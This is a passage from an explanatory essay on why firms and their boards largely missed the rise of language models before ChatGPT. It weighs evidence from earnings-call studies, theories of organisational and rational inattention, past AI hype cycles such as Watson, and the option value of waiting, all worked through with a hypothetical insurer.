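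A mention counted as actionable if it came with a detailed plan for using the technology, speculative if the plan was vague or missing, and irrelevant if it had little to do with the company's own business. If a report contained several kinds of mention, the team classified it by the most concrete one. About 60% of mentions were actionable.

Companies with such plans also spent more on research and development. After a company's first actionable mention of AI, its yearly spending rose by about 3.4% of its total assets, or 2.2% after allowing for its spending the year before. This is a large increase, since the sample average was 6%. Basnet and colleagues found a smaller and less certain increase after speculative mentions, and no clear increase after irrelevant ones. Some companies may have already been expanding their research when they started to write about AI, but even then their leaders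 were not treating the subject as entertainment.

Basnet and colleagues also conclude that investors rewarded only the actionable mentions. They measured a company's value by Tobin's Q, which they define as market value divided by book value, and compared each company with itself over time.

| Kind of mention introduced | Cases | Estimated change in Tobin's Q | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable | 202 | +4.7% | 0.049 |
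| Speculative | 92 | +2.1% | 0.490 |
| Irrelevant | 79 | +4.7% | 0.256 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the estimate for actionable mentions meets that threshold, but the estimate for irrelevant mentions is exactly the same size. The estimate for irrelevant mentions misses the threshold because it is based on fewer cases and is less precise. Going by its p-value, the true effect could be anywhere from about −3% to +13%. These figures therefore do not establish that investors could tell a plan from a passing remark. Basnet and colleagues also found no unusual movement in share prices in the days around the filing, and the effect of actionable mentions was not statistically significant among companies outside high technology. The result on research spending is more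 useful here.

Even that result provides little evidence about most companies. Basnet and colleagues counted only 250 cases of a company beginning to mention AI, so roughly nine companies in ten never did. The mentions came mostly after 2015 and mostly from the business equipment industry, which includes makers of computers and software. A business description is also a legal document about what the company does, so an insurer whose directors had been to three AI conferences and changed nothing would have had nothing about AI to report in it. The description would therefore omit AI whether the company's leaders had treated it as infotainment, sensibly decided to wait, or never heard of machine learning.

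An actionable mention of AI did not necessarily show foresight. A detailed plan in 2012 to read invoices with optical character recognition would have counted as actionable, but it would not have shown that the firm expected GPT-3.

### Talk and spending after ChatGPT

Earnings calls are less formal than annual filings, and an executive risks little by saying something hopeful about AI on one. In *AI Optimism and Uncertainty*, Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues found that the number of sentences mentioning AI on such calls rose more than fivefold in the year after ChatGPT's release. More than 30% of the sentences were optimistic and 10% were pessimistic. Their follow-up for the St. Louis Fed, *AI Hype or Reality?* (2024), asked whether this was "cheap talk" by comparing the calls with the spending companies reported in their annual filings, and found no similar rise in capital or research and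 development spending.

This supports the entertainment view less strongly than it appears to. The view is about how executives listen to talk about AI, but earnings calls record only what they say. An executive who praises AI to investors may have the practical aim of raising the share price. The comparison would also miss much real use of AI, because a firm that pays for it by monthly subscription will often record it as an ordinary running cost.

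Spending also takes time to follow talk. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, report that AI-related spending by listed US companies grew substantially in 2025. All the growth in capital and research spending came from the largest companies that were positive about AI. Their talk about AI in 2023 now looks more like an early sign of investment than a substitute for it, but it is still unclear whether the same is true of smaller companies.

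All of this happened after November 2022, once the technology was impossible to ignore. Before that, executives rarely connected AI with productivity when speaking to investors. According to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*, AI came up in 1.5% of their sentences about productivity in the last quarter of 2022 and in 15.6% three years later.

Conferences changed just as quickly. About 200 people attended Fortune's third annual AI conference in San Francisco, including senior executives from FedEx, Best Buy and IBM (Fortune, 2023). ChatGPT had only just appeared a year earlier, and now participants had plenty of examples from their own work. Fortune was describing its own event, so its account is probably somewhat favorable. Still, the format and audience were similar to before, and the difference was that attendees could now use the technology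 being presented. This suggests that leaders had been capable of taking AI seriously all along, but that many talks before 2022 gave them little reason to do so.

### What would settle it

No study appears to have measured what executives did after hearing talks about AI between 2012 and 2022. The entertainment view therefore rests on a plausible mechanism, good evidence about the press, and some anecdotes.

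A proper study would record which executives went to which talks, and track their firms' budgets, job advertisements, trials and board agendas over the following year. It would have to include firms that did nothing. Executives who choose to attend AI talks are probably keener on AI to begin with, so a fair comparison would ideally use an oversubscribed conference that gave out places by lottery. Researchers could also compare talks with different content. If firms reacted the same way to a talk with error rates and prices as to one with a film clip of AlphaGo, that would be good evidence that the content didn't matter to them.

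The study would have to be large. Suppose 5% of firms start an AI trial in a given year without hearing a talk, and a talk raises this to 8%. Researchers would need about 1,050 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few conferences draw that many firms.

It is too late to run the experiment for 2018, but many companies must still have attendance lists, calendars and board minutes from those years. These would be better evidence than interviews, since an executive asked today about a talk in 2018 knows how AI has developed since. The minutes might also show whether anyone who attended the conference was told to report on it, which neither the press studies nor the filings can show.

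## The view that nobody in the firm was charged with watching

On the third explanation, the minutes would show that nobody was told to follow AI progress and that no meeting had it on the agenda. The insurer may still have employed competent, curious people who could read OpenAI's papers, and its directors may have taken AI seriously.

### How an issue reaches the people who decide

The best-known theory of this kind is the attention-based view of the firm. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argues that a firm's behaviour depends on how it distributes its decision-makers' attention, meaning the time and effort they put into noticing, interpreting and dealing with things. The argument has three steps:

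1. Decision-makers can attend to only a few issues at once, and only those issues affect what they do.
2. Which issues they attend to depends on the situation they are in, more than on what sort of people they are.
3. The firm's rules, resources and relationships largely create that situation, because they settle who meets whom, how often, and to discuss what.

For the second step, Ocasio relies on field experiments about littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in a clean place than in a dirty one, but they littered even less when a single piece of litter already lay in the clean place, or when they had just watched someone else drop one. Imitation can't explain this further drop, and apparently seeing someone break the rule against littering reminded people of it.

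At the insurer, the claims director might report to the board on the backlog and the cost per letter, and the head of IT might report on outages, security and late projects. Either could raise the question of whether a program will soon write the letters, but neither would get into trouble for leaving it out.

Joseph et al. (2024), in *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm*, describe the theory as influential in research on strategy, but it can fit almost any outcome. One can say that a firm missed language models because it had no channel for them, or that it acted on them because it had one. A fair test would first describe a firm's meetings and roles, then use them to predict what its leaders would overlook.

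### When it makes sense not to look

In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims developed in the 2000s, people choose what to overlook. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, explain that all information is available in this theory but taking it in is costly, so people spend their attention where they expect it to pay. (The opacity explanation starts from the opposite assumption, that the information was not there to be had.)

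In the standard version, a decision-maker facing an unknown state of the world $x$ takes action $i$ with probability

$P(i \mid x) = \dfrac{P(i)\,e^{U(i,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_j P(j)\,e^{U(j,x)/\lambda}}$

where $U(i,x)$ is the payoff, $\lambda$ is the cost of processing a unit of information, and $P(i)$ is how often the decision-maker takes action $i$ on average over all states. If information is cheap or the stakes are high, the payoffs dominate and the choice follows the facts. If information is expensive, $P(i)$ dominates, and the decision-maker mostly does what seemed best beforehand. And if $P(i)$ is zero for "prepare for language models", the firm never prepares, however much it would have gained. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that a strong enough prior belief can lead people to consider only one action. They also use the theory to explain why companies and governments prepare too little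 for rare events such as financial crises and pandemics.

A thorough study of language models would cost the insurer \$0.5 million. If the models are going to change the business, the study has a 30% chance of revealing it in time, and knowing early would be worth \$50 million. If the board thinks the models will change the business with probability $b$, it should value the study at $b \times 0.3 \times 50$, or $15b$, million dollars. The study breaks even when $b$ is about 3.3%, so a board that believes 2% values it at \$0.3 million and skips it, while one that believes 10% values it at \$1.5 million and pays for it.

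Both boards are reasoning correctly, but only the board at 10% will commission a study that could show it was wrong. If AI is going to matter, that board's first study has a 30% chance of showing this. If the study finds nothing, the board's belief should drop to about 7%, which still justifies another. The board would stop after four fruitless studies, with its belief at 2.6%, but four independent studies would have had a 76% chance of revealing the change. The board at 2% stays at 2% whether or not AI is going to matter, because it has declined the study that could have corrected that figure. It learns the truth only when something like ChatGPT lets it look at no cost.

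The low belief may also have been reasonable. In 2018 a board could have ordered similar studies of blockchain, virtual reality, 3D printing and many other technologies. At a 2% belief in each, 20 such studies would have cost \$10 million and returned \$6 million on average. The theory takes the prior belief as given, so we cannot use it to judge whether 2% was reasonable for language models.

The trial with 20 made-up claims, however, might have taken only \$5,000 worth of staff time, compared with half a million dollars for the study. Even if the trial had only a 3% chance of revealing the change, it would have been worth \$30,000 to the board at 2%. Rational inattention can therefore justify skipping the study but not the trial. Ocasio's theory better explains why the insurer skipped the trial. The board never turned it down, because it was nobody's job to propose it.

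### IT departments, budgets and bonuses

Three ordinary features of large firms could plausibly have made this worse, but direct evidence that any of them kept language models off a board's agenda is hard to find.

A board that does think of AI will often hand it to the IT department, whose head usually has to keep systems running, secure and within budget rather than track AI progress. In 2019, a head of IT would reasonably have told the board about products the firm could buy that year, which were often disappointing. Forecasting what programs would be able to write in 2023 was a different task, and the board would have had to ask for it.

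Firms also tend to plan a year at a time. A firm that sets its budget every autumn did so three times between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Each time, a proposal to keep testing language models would have competed with proposals that promised a definite saving. A 2022 survey of 2,620 business leaders by the consultancy Deloitte, summarised in AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), is consistent with this. Although 94% of the leaders called AI important to their organisation's success, 37% chose proving the business value as a main obstacle to starting AI projects, and 34% chose a lack of executive commitment.

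Executive pay can also discourage a firm from doing the study. The study is worth \$1.5 million to a firm whose board puts the probability at 10%, and it costs \$500,000, all of which comes out of this year's profit. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the gain will arrive while it still counts towards the chief executive's bonus, a chief executive who thinks mainly of the bonus will value the study at \$375,000 and skip it, even though the shareholders would want it.

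### Counting mentions of AI

Earnings calls give a rough quarterly record of what was on leaders' minds, or at least of what they chose to tell investors. AI now comes up on most of them. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*, counted for the data company FactSet and found the term on 337 of 498 calls in the spring of 2026. (The S&P 500 is an index of large US companies.)

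An earlier wave of companies had also talked about AI on their calls. Kantrowitz's *We're In An Artificial Intelligence Hype Cycle* cites Bloomberg data showing that six companies mentioned AI in the first quarter of 2013, 107 in the third quarter of 2016 and 244 in the first quarter of 2017. Starbucks and Mastercard were among them. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Kantrowitz that expectations in some cases ran far ahead of the technology.

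Whether mentions of AI on earnings calls declined before ChatGPT depends on what one searches for. *Charting AI's Journey Through Earnings Transcripts*, an article by the bank Baker Boyer for its clients, reports a gradual decline over the five years before ChatGPT. Such a decline would be strong evidence for the organisational view, since leaders would have been losing interest in the years when GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared. Other sources used different methods. Butters (2023), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing "AI" on Q1 Earnings Calls*, searched for the abbreviation, while the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, used five terms. Soto (2025), in *Research in Commotion*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, didn't use keywords and instead compared the meaning of executives' statements with that of research papers.

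| Measure | What it covers | Course before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Baker Boyer | S&P 500 calls with "artificial intelligence" or "generative AI" | Up in 2016–17, then gradually down, to 22 companies in the last quarter of 2022 |
| Butters | S&P 500 companies that said "AI" | About 11 a quarter in 2013–18, about 55 a quarter in 2018–22 |
| AI Index | Fortune 500 calls with any of five terms, including "machine learning" | 225 in 2018, 306 in 2021, 268 in 2022 |
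| Soto | Similarity of calls to computer-science papers, 4,589 firms | Peak in late 2015, slight dip, steady rise from 2018 |

The figures for Butters are calculated from the published averages of 57 companies over five years and 34 over ten. Averages can hide a decline within the five years, but the newsletter Opening Bell Daily reports that a later FactSet count of 306 companies was six times the number in the quarter before ChatGPT's release, which was therefore about 51. This suggests that the count for "AI" was roughly level from 2018 to 2022.

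FactSet's count of 78 companies for the fourth quarter of 2022, a record at the time, is less useful than it looks. Companies discuss a quarter's results after it ends, so most of those calls took place in early 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. The bank may have dated its calls differently, so the search term may not explain the whole gap between its 22 companies and FactSet's 78.

Counts from 2024 show most clearly that the search term matters. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Buzz Has Faded on Company Earnings Calls* (2024) reported that mentions of "artificial intelligence" had dropped sharply. For the same round of calls, Butters (2025), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing “AI” on Earnings Calls*, counted 212 companies that said "AI", a record at the time. People probably shorten a phrase once it is familiar, and this habit could explain some or all of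 the decline that the bank found after 2017.

Some counts of AI mentions on earnings calls are too inconsistent to use. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) puts the share of US earnings calls that mentioned AI in 2018 at 0.42%, in a sample of 3,000 companies. If each company held four calls a year, that would be about 50 calls, yet the later edition found 225 among the Fortune 500 alone. The two editions must have been measuring different things.

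Soto's method does not rely on matching exact words. A language model turned each answer on a call into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and did the same for the abstracts of the 100 most-cited computer-science papers of each year. An answer scored highly if its numbers were close to the average for the previous three years' papers. The method picked up the driver-assistance company Mobileye discussing deep learning in early 2015, but also a drug company describing its "big data" approach to cancer, which is a looser fit. The papers also change every year, so scores might rise partly because research had moved closer to what businesses talk about.

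Still, growth in a company's capital spending was about one percentage point higher in the quarters after its score rose by one standard deviation, and this lasted for about a year. The relation also holds in data that end in 2015. A count of the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" had no clear relation to company value or to share prices after the call. If strategic attention means committing time and staff, keyword counts seem to be a poor measure of it. The scores seem better, and they were rising before ChatGPT. Soto found a break in the trend in nearly every industry at some point between 2019 and 2022.

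### Productivity talk

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), the study in which executives described nearly all of AI's productivity gains as still to come, covers a narrower kind of talk, about productivity. Serdar Ozkan, Aakash Kalyani and Nicholas Sullivan searched about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 listed US firms for sentences with a word such as "productive" or "efficiency", and extracted each one with the sentences on either side. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant uses, such as "a productive meeting", which left roughly 911,000 sentences. The model also classified whether the speaker was talking about AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the change had already happened.

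AI's share of these sentences rose from near zero before ChatGPT to about 15%, growing quickly in 2023, staying flat in 2024 and growing quickly again in 2025. Of the sentences that involved AI, 95% described productivity as increasing, compared with 75% of the others. The most common AI phrase in 2023 was "generative AI", but from 2025 executives increasingly said "using AI" and "AI tools", which suggests that more of them had AI in use.

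By FactSet's count, about 50 companies a quarter mentioned AI before ChatGPT, but the near-zero share shows that executives hardly ever described it as a way to get more work out of the same staff, which is what a letter-writing program would offer an insurer. The method misses some relevant remarks. In 2022, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that \$100 million spent on risk and fraud systems had cut losses by \$100 million to \$200 million, a remark that contains no productivity word.

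The study also shows how other business can crowd a topic off the agenda. Executives talked far less about productivity of any kind in early 2020, when the pandemic had them discussing demand, supply chains and staffing instead. OpenAI published GPT-3 that May, when a board that might have made time to discuss it in 2019 was probably too busy.

### Whether silence means inattention

All of this evidence depends on earnings calls reflecting what leaders were thinking about, which there are good reasons to doubt. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) describes calls as a mixture of disclosure and performance, in which executives report the numbers and frame the firm's story for analysts. A firm could have been testing GPT-3 without mentioning it, because the test was too small to interest investors or because competitors were listening. Opening Bell Daily similarly suggests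 that AI may not yet matter enough to the results of companies that still don't mention it.

Executives may also have discussed the subject under another name. Gartner (2018), a research and advisory firm, analysed 110 S&P 500 calls from the first half of 2018 and found that 68% mentioned digitalization. Some of those calls must have included machine learning.

Firms' behaviour also supports the objection. In surveys by the consultancy McKinsey, reproduced in the AI Index, the share of organisations using AI in at least one function was 20% in 2017, 56% in 2021 and 50% in 2022. The surveys probably overstate the level of adoption, as private surveys of AI tend to, but it is hard to believe that adoption more than doubled while leaders were ignoring AI.

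So the objection shows that leaders had not stopped paying attention to AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they were watching language models. In late 2022 the chief executive of Humana, a large health insurer, told investors about an in-house AI system that matched incoming faxes to the right authorisation requests. This was real attention to AI, but to a program that sorts documents. Ca' Zorzi, Manu and Lopardo (2025), in *Verba volant, transcripta manent*, used language models to search S&P 500 calls from 2014 to 2023 for mentions of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and found that they rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. Firms may well have put people in charge of AI projects without making anyone responsible for asking what AI would be able to do next.

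A few firms were closer to the new technology. In McKinsey's 2022 survey, 11% of organisations said they had built transformers, the type of model that includes GPT-3, into at least one part of the business. ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year, so it can hardly have influenced many of these answers. Somebody in each of these organisations was therefore already working with a relative of GPT-3. Testing the organisational view would require knowing whether those people had any way of telling the board about it, which the survey did not cover.

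### Technology chiefs and boards

*Strategic Directions for AI* (Li, Li and colleagues, *MIS Quarterly*, 2021) examined AI orientation, meaning a firm's overall direction and goals for introducing and using AI, in 1,454 listed Chinese firms. Firms with a chief information officer had a stronger AI orientation, and this link was stronger where the board had more varied education, more experience of research and development, or experience with AI.

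These board characteristics made no such difference to the firms' orientation towards conventional information technology. A board presumably doesn't need special knowledge to approve a new payroll system, because it already understands payroll. But a specialist who proposes an AI project needs someone on the board who can tell whether it is important. Ocasio's theory predicts this, since an issue needs both a route to the board and people there who recognise it.

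The finding also complicates the complaint about IT departments. If handing AI to a technology chief simply led firms to neglect it, firms with a CIO should have done no better than firms without one. In an article for FutureCIO, the researchers explain that CIOs provide the technical understanding needed to connect AI with the firm's aims. Delegation may do harm mainly where the board cannot understand what its specialist reports.

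Two other studies of Chinese listed companies have similar findings. *Can executives’ digital background develop the level of AI utilization in enterprises* covers 2012 to 2022 and links having more executives with digital backgrounds to greater use of AI. *Alumni Networks, Board Characteristics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2026) finds, in data for 2018, that companies whose chairpersons had stronger ties to fellow alumni adopted more AI. These ties are an informal channel through which a chairperson might hear about a new technology.

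The direction of cause is uncertain. A firm that already wants to use AI may hire a CIO and look for directors who understand the subject, so the interest may come before the experts. Results from Chinese firms may not apply to firms in the United States or Italy, because the Chinese government had made AI a national priority in 2017. The studies also measured only firms' orientation toward AI and their use of it. A firm could do well on both in 2019 with face recognition and fraud detection without anticipating that a program would soon write its letters. The studies make it likely that knowledgeable people at the top lead to more activity on AI, but they don't show whether such people would have paid attention to the right developments.

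## The view that executives were right to wait

Suppose someone at the insurance company had asked the board in 2021 for $10 million to rebuild the claims department around a language model. According to the fourth explanation, the board should have refused, even if it understood AI well. Promises about AI had been failing for more than sixty years, the company could always invest later, and any savings would have taken years to arrive.

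### Sixty years of promises

A hype discount can be rational. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that programs will write acceptable letters within five years, and a famous researcher then announces that they will. If researchers announce 90% of the breakthroughs that are coming, and also announce one in 30% of the cases where none is coming, the board should raise its estimate to 25%. But if past disappointments have convinced the board that researchers announce a breakthrough in 80% of the cases where none is coming, it should raise its estimate only to about 11%.

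The disappointments began early. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1966 an official committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and none would soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. After a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973, the British government stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. Researchers call such slumps AI winters. They introduced the term in 1984, during a boom in expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists), because they feared businesses again expected too much.

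Muehlhauser (2016), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that people often exaggerate the history of failed AI predictions. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Yet the business professors Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith still listed the quotation among AI's failed prophecies in May 2021, according to Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big "AI Takeover" Come at a Cost*. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought human-level machines were more than 50 years away, or after 2022.

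Expert systems saved some firms money. By 1986, one that configured orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use by 1988 and was saving about $10 million a year. A board that ignored all talk of AI in 1985 would have missed savings like these, which came from narrow tasks that the firms understood well.

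### Watson, driverless cars and radiologists

Few executives in 2021 remembered the Lighthill report, but most had heard of Watson. After it won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM advertised it as a technology for medicine, finance and law. Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, reports that David Ferrucci, the scientist behind it, had warned colleagues that they had built it for trivia questions and that it might fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. IBM nevertheless spent more than $4 billion buying companies with medical data. The MD Anderson Cancer Center spent four years and $62 million on a Watson system to advise cancer doctors, then shut the project down. Watson had trouble interpreting doctors' notes, and it lost access to patient data when the hospital changed its records system.

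Business readers could follow Watson's disappointing record as it unfolded. In June 2017, Darrow wrote in Fortune that Watson had promised a lot and that its profits were unclear (*Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*, 2017). In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to a private equity firm. SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022) gives no price, but cites a report that IBM had wanted at least $1 billion. An executive who followed only the business pages would have heard about the sale, but probably not that OpenAI made its tuned versions of GPT-3 the default for customers that same month.

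Forecasts of driverless cars went wrong more publicly. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that through 2017, car makers, software developers and ride-hailing firms such as Uber were predicting them by 2022 at the latest. The roboticist Rodney Brooks kept a list of car executives' forecasts, and none had come true as of 2024, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Brooks had started publishing his own dated predictions in January 2018 because of the hype he saw. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) recalls a general belief that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. A board in 2021 could see only the missed dates. Driverless taxis did arrive later, and by November 2026 Waymo's were giving more than half a million rides a week.

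The third case involves a highly qualified researcher, Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had won the ImageNet contest. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two other eminent AI researchers on stage objected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that ten years later radiologists were in demand, and that their average salary in 2025 was $571,000. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

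However, the radiology forecast combined a claim about what programs would be able to do with advice about jobs, and the advice failed much more clearly than the claim. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in his slides *AI as Normal Technology* that demand for radiologists does not seem to depend on any identified ability in which they outperform AI. Hinton has since said that he was right about the direction but expected the change too soon, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. The radiology case therefore gave an insurer a good reason to hesitate over $10 million, because it might still need its clerks after a program could write letters. But the insurer could not tell from that case whether a program would soon be able to write them.

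### Whether old failures said anything about GPT-3

The main objection to the hype discount is that these failures involved different methods. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network. Most of the programs that disappointed people in the following decades instead relied on hand-written rules, so their failure was weak evidence about networks that learn from examples.

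Watson's cancer adviser also worked differently from GPT-3. An investigation by the health news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital had taught it which treatments to recommend. It searched the medical literature only for material to support those recommendations. GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of text, without experts supplying the answers one by one.

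It would be harsh to expect a board to know this, since IBM's marketing obscured it. When reporters asked whether relying on one hospital made the advice biased, the head of Watson Health replied that the sheer amount of data removed any bias. Specialists were also still cautious about language programs. *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019), published less than two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as saying that these programs were doing "incredibly better" than five years earlier but were "still incredibly worse than humans". An executive could reasonably have decided not to buy anything because the programs were still so much worse than humans, though their improvement over five years was a reason to check again in a year.

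A hype discount also applies only to what people say about a product, and buyers can often test the product instead of deciding how far to trust the advertising. One Danish hospital compared the recommendations of IBM's Watson with those of its own cancer doctors, found that they agreed about 33% of the time, and decided not to buy. The test showed that Watson didn't fit the hospital's practice, though not that its recommendations were wrong, and it cost a small fraction of the $62 million that MD Anderson spent.

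### What waiting is worth

Even a board that believed the promises might have done better to wait. Suppose there is a 30% chance that language models will soon be good enough for the insurer's \$10 million project to bring in \$30 million, and a 70% chance that it will bring in nothing. Investing now would bring in \$9 million on average, for an average loss of \$1 million. If the board waits until it knows, and invests only if the models are good enough, it has a 30% chance of making \$20 million and otherwise loses nothing, for an average gain of \$6 million. Starting late might let competitors get ahead and cut the payoff to \$22 million, but the average gain from waiting would still be \$3.6 million.

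More generally, let $I$ be the cost of the project, $p$ the chance that it works, $V$ the payoff from starting now and $V'$ the payoff from starting late. Investing now is worth $pV - I$ and waiting is worth $p(V' - I)$, as long as $V'$ is larger than $I$. Waiting is better when

$(1-p)I > p(V - V')$

The left side is what the firm saves on average by not paying for a failure, and the right side is what it loses on average by being late to a success. The table gives average profits in millions of dollars for the insurer's project.

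| Chance that the models are good enough | Invest now | Wait, payoff still 30 | Wait, payoff cut to 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 40% | 2 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 8 | 12 | 7.2 |

At a 40% chance of success, the project makes money on average, but the board should still wait. Given the lower payoff from investing late, investing at once is better only if the chance of success is above about 56%. Very few people in 2021 could have justified that figure for a letter-writing program, so this is a strong argument for refusing the \$10 million.

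But the calculation assumes that the board hears the news promptly. If nobody at the insurer is watching, it finds out from newspaper coverage of ChatGPT, and by then a competitor that has been testing the models may be well ahead. Suppose the payoff has dropped to \$14 million by then. Waiting is worth only \$1.2 million instead of \$3.6 million, so the board should have been willing to pay up to \$2.4 million to keep watch. Each run of the trial with 20 made-up claims would have cost about \$5,000. The \$14 million is only an assumption, and the real penalty for inattention may have been smaller, since a firm that began testing when OpenAI dropped its waiting list would have had a lead of only about a year. Still, a few days' work a year would have been worthwhile unless the penalty was very small.

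The option argument therefore excuses a board for not investing, but not for failing to keep checking the technology. A board that refuses the \$10 million is using its option if it asks for a new trial every six months. If it never returns to the subject, its accounts for 2021 will be the same, but it will probably notice good news only when its competitors do.

Looking also helps with decisions other than whether to buy AI. In 2021 the insurer may have been about to sign a ten-year lease on offices for its claims staff, or a long contract with a company that typed its letters. It couldn't put off these decisions until it was clear how the technology would develop. A board that thought there was a 30% chance of needing far fewer clerks could sensibly have paid a little more for a shorter lease while spending nothing on language models.

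Sometimes a firm can learn what it needs to know only by trying something on a small scale. If a firm could learn from a \$1 million pilot, in time to keep the full payoff of \$30 million, whether the models are good enough, the pilot would be worth \$5 million on average, more than waiting for the news and starting late. Rahul Kapoor, a management professor at the Wharton School, recommends roughly this approach for generative AI. He thinks firms should run pilots without committing early to one supplier or use, and that "blind acceleration or passive waiting" is rarely the best choice. This is good advice for firms that can test the right technology, but many of firms' pilots in 2017 used programs trained on their own records, and firms would have learned little about GPT-3 even from a successful one.

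### Gains that take years

Waiting costs firms less if a technology brings little profit in its early years. IMF (2025) recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power contributed to British growth only after 1830. Steam required moving workers into factories, electricity required new production lines, and computers required firms to reorganise their offices. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies because many industries can use them.

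In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) modelled how this affects the statistics. Suppose the insurer's 100 clerks write 1,000 letters a day, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the department around new software. The other 90 write 900 letters, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm is building something valuable that its accounts mostly omit. Once the new system works, all 100 clerks write 1,300 letters, and productivity seems to jump by 44%, partly because nobody counted the redesign as output. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level if the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software is counted.

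Executives who invested early should therefore have expected a dip, and those who stayed out avoided it. But the J-curve also weakens one of the best arguments for waiting. In the 2019 survey by Ransbotham and colleagues, 65% of respondents were not yet seeing value from their recent AI investments, but some of their firms may have been in the dip, so the figure does not prove that the investments were poor. If gains come only after years of reorganisation, a firm that waits for others to show a profit also starts its own reorganisation late.

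Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of a method, product development, early use, and slower changes in organisations, laws and habits, and argue that each stage limits how fast the effects arrive. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, but gradually, even if its capabilities improve quickly. The Stack's *What 'went wrong' with GenAI in business and the enterprise?* reports that after ChatGPT's release, Narayanan predicted large firms would need about a decade, not a year, to adopt such tools.

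In its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI found that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. According to the report's chapter on the economy, 70% of organisations use it in at least one function. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having access to a tool, or trying it, is very different from changing how one works. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained its more powerful "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. In *AI*, arpitrage notes that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These figures are old for a technology that changes this fast, but they suggest that a firm with no plan in November 2022 still had time to make one.

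Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI can differ in kind from earlier inventions even if its effects are gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Their concession is more important now that AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it matters more for firms deciding today whether to wait than for judging a board in 2021. Even if the thesis is right, it concerns AI's effects and not its capabilities, so a board could have accepted it and still expected a program that wrote good letters by 2023.

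Firms could also rent language models, which favoured waiting. An insurer that had built nothing could use the same model as its competitors from the day OpenAI offered it, and pay by the amount of text. In March 2023 OpenAI began renting out the model behind ChatGPT for a tenth of what it had charged for its best earlier one. In the worked example, renting keeps the late payoff close to \$30 million. The need to reorganise lowers that payoff, because an insurer cannot rent the advantage of a competitor that has already rebuilt its claims department. Before 2022, however, hardly any insurer could have rebuilt its claims department around a language model, because the models were not yet reliable enough. Waiting therefore gave competitors little lead, and the case for not investing is strongest in the years when firms are accused of having missed the technology.

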